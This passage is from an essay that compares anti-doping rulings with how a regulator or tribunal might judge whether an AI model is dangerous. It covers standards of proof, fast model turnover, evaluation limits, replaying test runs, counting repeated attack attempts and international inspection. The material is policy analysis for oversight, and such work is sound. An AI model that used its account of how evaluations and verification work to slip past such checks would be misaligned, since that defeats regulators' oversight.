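When a measurement is uncertain, doping rules favor the athlete. WADA adds a margin to the threshold, and panels require more than a balance of probability, so some dopers escape. The rules are much harsher on an athlete who cannot explain a steroid that is clearly present, but a borderline AI result is closer to the first case, because the measurement itself is in doubt.

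The best reason not to copy this approach is that some harms from AI could be severe and permanent. Sport can reassign a doper's medal years later, though that doesn't fully make up for the loss to the athlete who should have won it. Nobody could undo an epidemic that a model had helped someone start, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded copies. Blackstone's preference for letting the guilty escape also protects people from punishment, whereas restricting a model is more like requiring drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. If clearing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a safe one, then under the *k*/(*k* + 1) formula a regulator should act when the probability that the model is dangerous is only 10 percent.

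Some companies already tend toward this approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, discusses a "safety buffer" that apparently allows for the possibility that tests understate what a model will do after later improvements. The graders wanted more evidence that the buffer was wide enough.

Restricting a safe model also harms people outside the company. Programmers lose a tool for finding security flaws before attackers do, and cautious developers may fall behind rivals in countries without the rule. If the regulator restricts nearly every new model, people can no longer use its findings to tell which ones are dangerous.

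In the three-expert example, suppose a regulator judges 100 models, two of them dangerous, and starts restricting a model when one expert is concerned instead of requiring two. On average, the regulator would catch about 0.2 more dangerous models and restrict about 24 more safe ones. The change would be worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model were more than about 120 times as bad as restricting a safe one. That is easy to believe of a model that could help kill millions of people, but not of one that makes fraud slightly easier.

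Weaker evidence should also be enough for a shorter restriction, because holding a model back for three weeks while a second evaluator tests it is far less burdensome than banning it. A regulator could therefore keep the doping formula but would need a different threshold for each kind of harm and restriction.

### Slow rulings and short-lived models

CAS took 19 months to clear Koki Ikeda on appeal. The leading AI model changes much more often than that. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on one index of model capabilities had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. According to Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, no model since GPT-4 had led for much more than three months. At that pace, about a dozen models would take the lead during an appeal as long as Ikeda's.

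A late ruling could still decide whether a model's safeguards must stay, since a model does not become harmless when a rival overtakes it. But the ruling might achieve little, because many other models might have the disputed ability by then. AISI has estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks double every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would double about four times in 19 months.

Sports tribunals have sometimes moved faster. The panel in Beijing heard Kamila Valieva's case overnight, although it decided only whether she could skate. An AI tribunal would need deadlines of weeks, and it would have to be especially careful with temporary restrictions, which could last for most of a model's commercial life.

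### Few models to learn from

Anti-doping has thousands of cases and test results to learn from, while AISI had 11 recent models when it studied how much computing its cyber tasks require. The panel in Andrus Veerpalu's case thought 45 men were too few to set a growth hormone limit. Eleven models would be far too few to set a comparable limit, particularly since a few companies build most of them.

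A growth hormone limit depends on what is normal, but a capability threshold can instead depend on whether a model does something that a skilled person can do. A regulator can test people to set that standard. ARC Prize tried its games on about 500 members of the public before releasing them. Experts in virology or hacking are harder to recruit, but they still far outnumber frontier models.

Evaluators are also running out of hard tasks. The longest of AISI's narrow cyber tasks would take a person 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest ones nearly every time. These results show that both models are above a threshold of a few hours, but not whether they are above a 20-hour threshold.

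Connecting test scores with real harm is even harder. WADA can pay for a study in which volunteers take a drug and laboratories measure their urine. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they use harmless substitutes and have to argue about how well these represent the real task. More cases would not settle that disagreement. An AI tribunal would need to hear the arguments openly and publish its reasons, because its first few rulings would be the only precedents.

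### Where AI is easier to judge

AI evaluators have an advantage over doping laboratories because they can test an exact copy of a model as often as necessary. By contrast, the panel in Alberto Contador's case had to guess whether meat that no longer existed had been contaminated.

AI evaluators may also be able to replay a disputed test run exactly. Models often give different answers to the same question, partly because they choose words at random and partly because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six obstacles to exact repetition and a way to remove each one. For example, the developer can record the starting numbers for the random choices and use whole-number arithmetic. A tribunal could then check whether a log was genuine by running the model again, even without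 a leaked copy like the one in the Moscow case. But a replay shows only what happened in that run, so evaluators need new runs to measure the model's ability.

Unlimited retesting also causes problems, so the Code restricts repeated analysis of the runner's urine. If a model succeeds at an attack 1 percent of the time, an evaluator who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. That success may indicate a real danger, because an attacker can keep trying too. But the rule should fix the number of attempts in advance, based on how many a real attacker could realistically make.

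Several evaluators can also work on the same question at once. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes work alongside Irregular, another model evaluator, that also supports giving recent models large token budgets. Agreement between evaluators who use different tools and tasks is stronger evidence than a B sample tested in the same laboratory.

### Consent and secrets

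The runner accepts CAS's authority because she cannot race otherwise. A government can put an AI company in much the same position by making tests a condition of selling its models, so consent is not a major obstacle within one country. The EU already imposes duties on developers of the most capable models.

The comparison fails on enforcement between countries. WADA can threaten to exclude a sport from the Olympics because the Games can go on without that sport, but no international body controls anything that the United States or China needs in order to develop AI. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) suggests that countries could suspend access to each other's markets as one possible penalty for breaking an agreement, but that also hurts the country imposing it. He adds that a country confident of gaining a lasting lead would have little reason to accept monitoring.

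Governments can learn something about a rival's AI development without its permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images, whistleblowers, energy use, customs records and financial records as sources of evidence. These can help locate a secret data center or suggest that a large training run is under way, but they cannot show whether a model can design a weapon. That requires running the model, so verifying a capability takes more cooperation than verifying a limit on computing. If a state refuses to provide the model, the comparison with doping fails because there is no sample to test.

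Refusal is more likely in AI than in sport because inspection could expose more secrets. A urine sample can reveal private medical facts about one athlete, but access to a model and its records could reveal a company's most valuable work and a government's military plans. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the other side remains uncertain and demands more, and the demand increases the first state's fear. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

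Baker and colleagues describe tests that would protect secrets by giving only a yes or no answer. Such an answer might satisfy an inspector, but nobody could properly appeal against it. Floyd Landis's lawyers could challenge his result only because they had the laboratory's records. An AI tribunal would probably have to let approved experts for each side examine the full records in a secure place, and each state would have to trust the other's experts with them.

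### What nuclear and chemical inspection add

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long dealt with reluctant states. It compares what a state declares with what inspectors find and with other information, such as news reports and trade data (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Anti-doping has no comparable routine for checking a national agency, and WADA depended on a whistleblower in the Moscow case.

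The IAEA's history also shows why declarations are not enough. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems. But an earlier system that focused on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. States then accepted much more intrusive checks. They protected their secrets by escorting inspectors and examining the inspectors' equipment, and AI inspections could use the same methods.

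Nuclear inspectors mostly count things, such as uranium and missiles. AI inspectors could count chips, but not abilities. The chemical weapons treaty is a little closer to the AI problem, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. It allows inspections with as little as 12 hours' notice, but states have been unwilling to demand them.

The nuclear and chemical weapons inspection systems both lack a tribunal that can settle a dispute and impose a penalty. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that the IAEA cannot punish a country and depends on the UN Security Council and individual governments to act. The chemical weapons organization suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked tougher measures. In a doping case, by contrast, a panel applies known rules of proof, either side can appeal, and a ban takes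 effect in every sport without a political vote.

Inspection handles uncertain evidence better than doping rules do. Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses, from asking for an explanation, to investigating one site closely, to demanding more access or, in an extreme case, a temporary shutdown. Doping rules class unclear laboratory results as atypical findings, but a panel must eventually decide whether the athlete broke a rule. Two governments arguing over a model might agree to another inspection long before either would accept a verdict.
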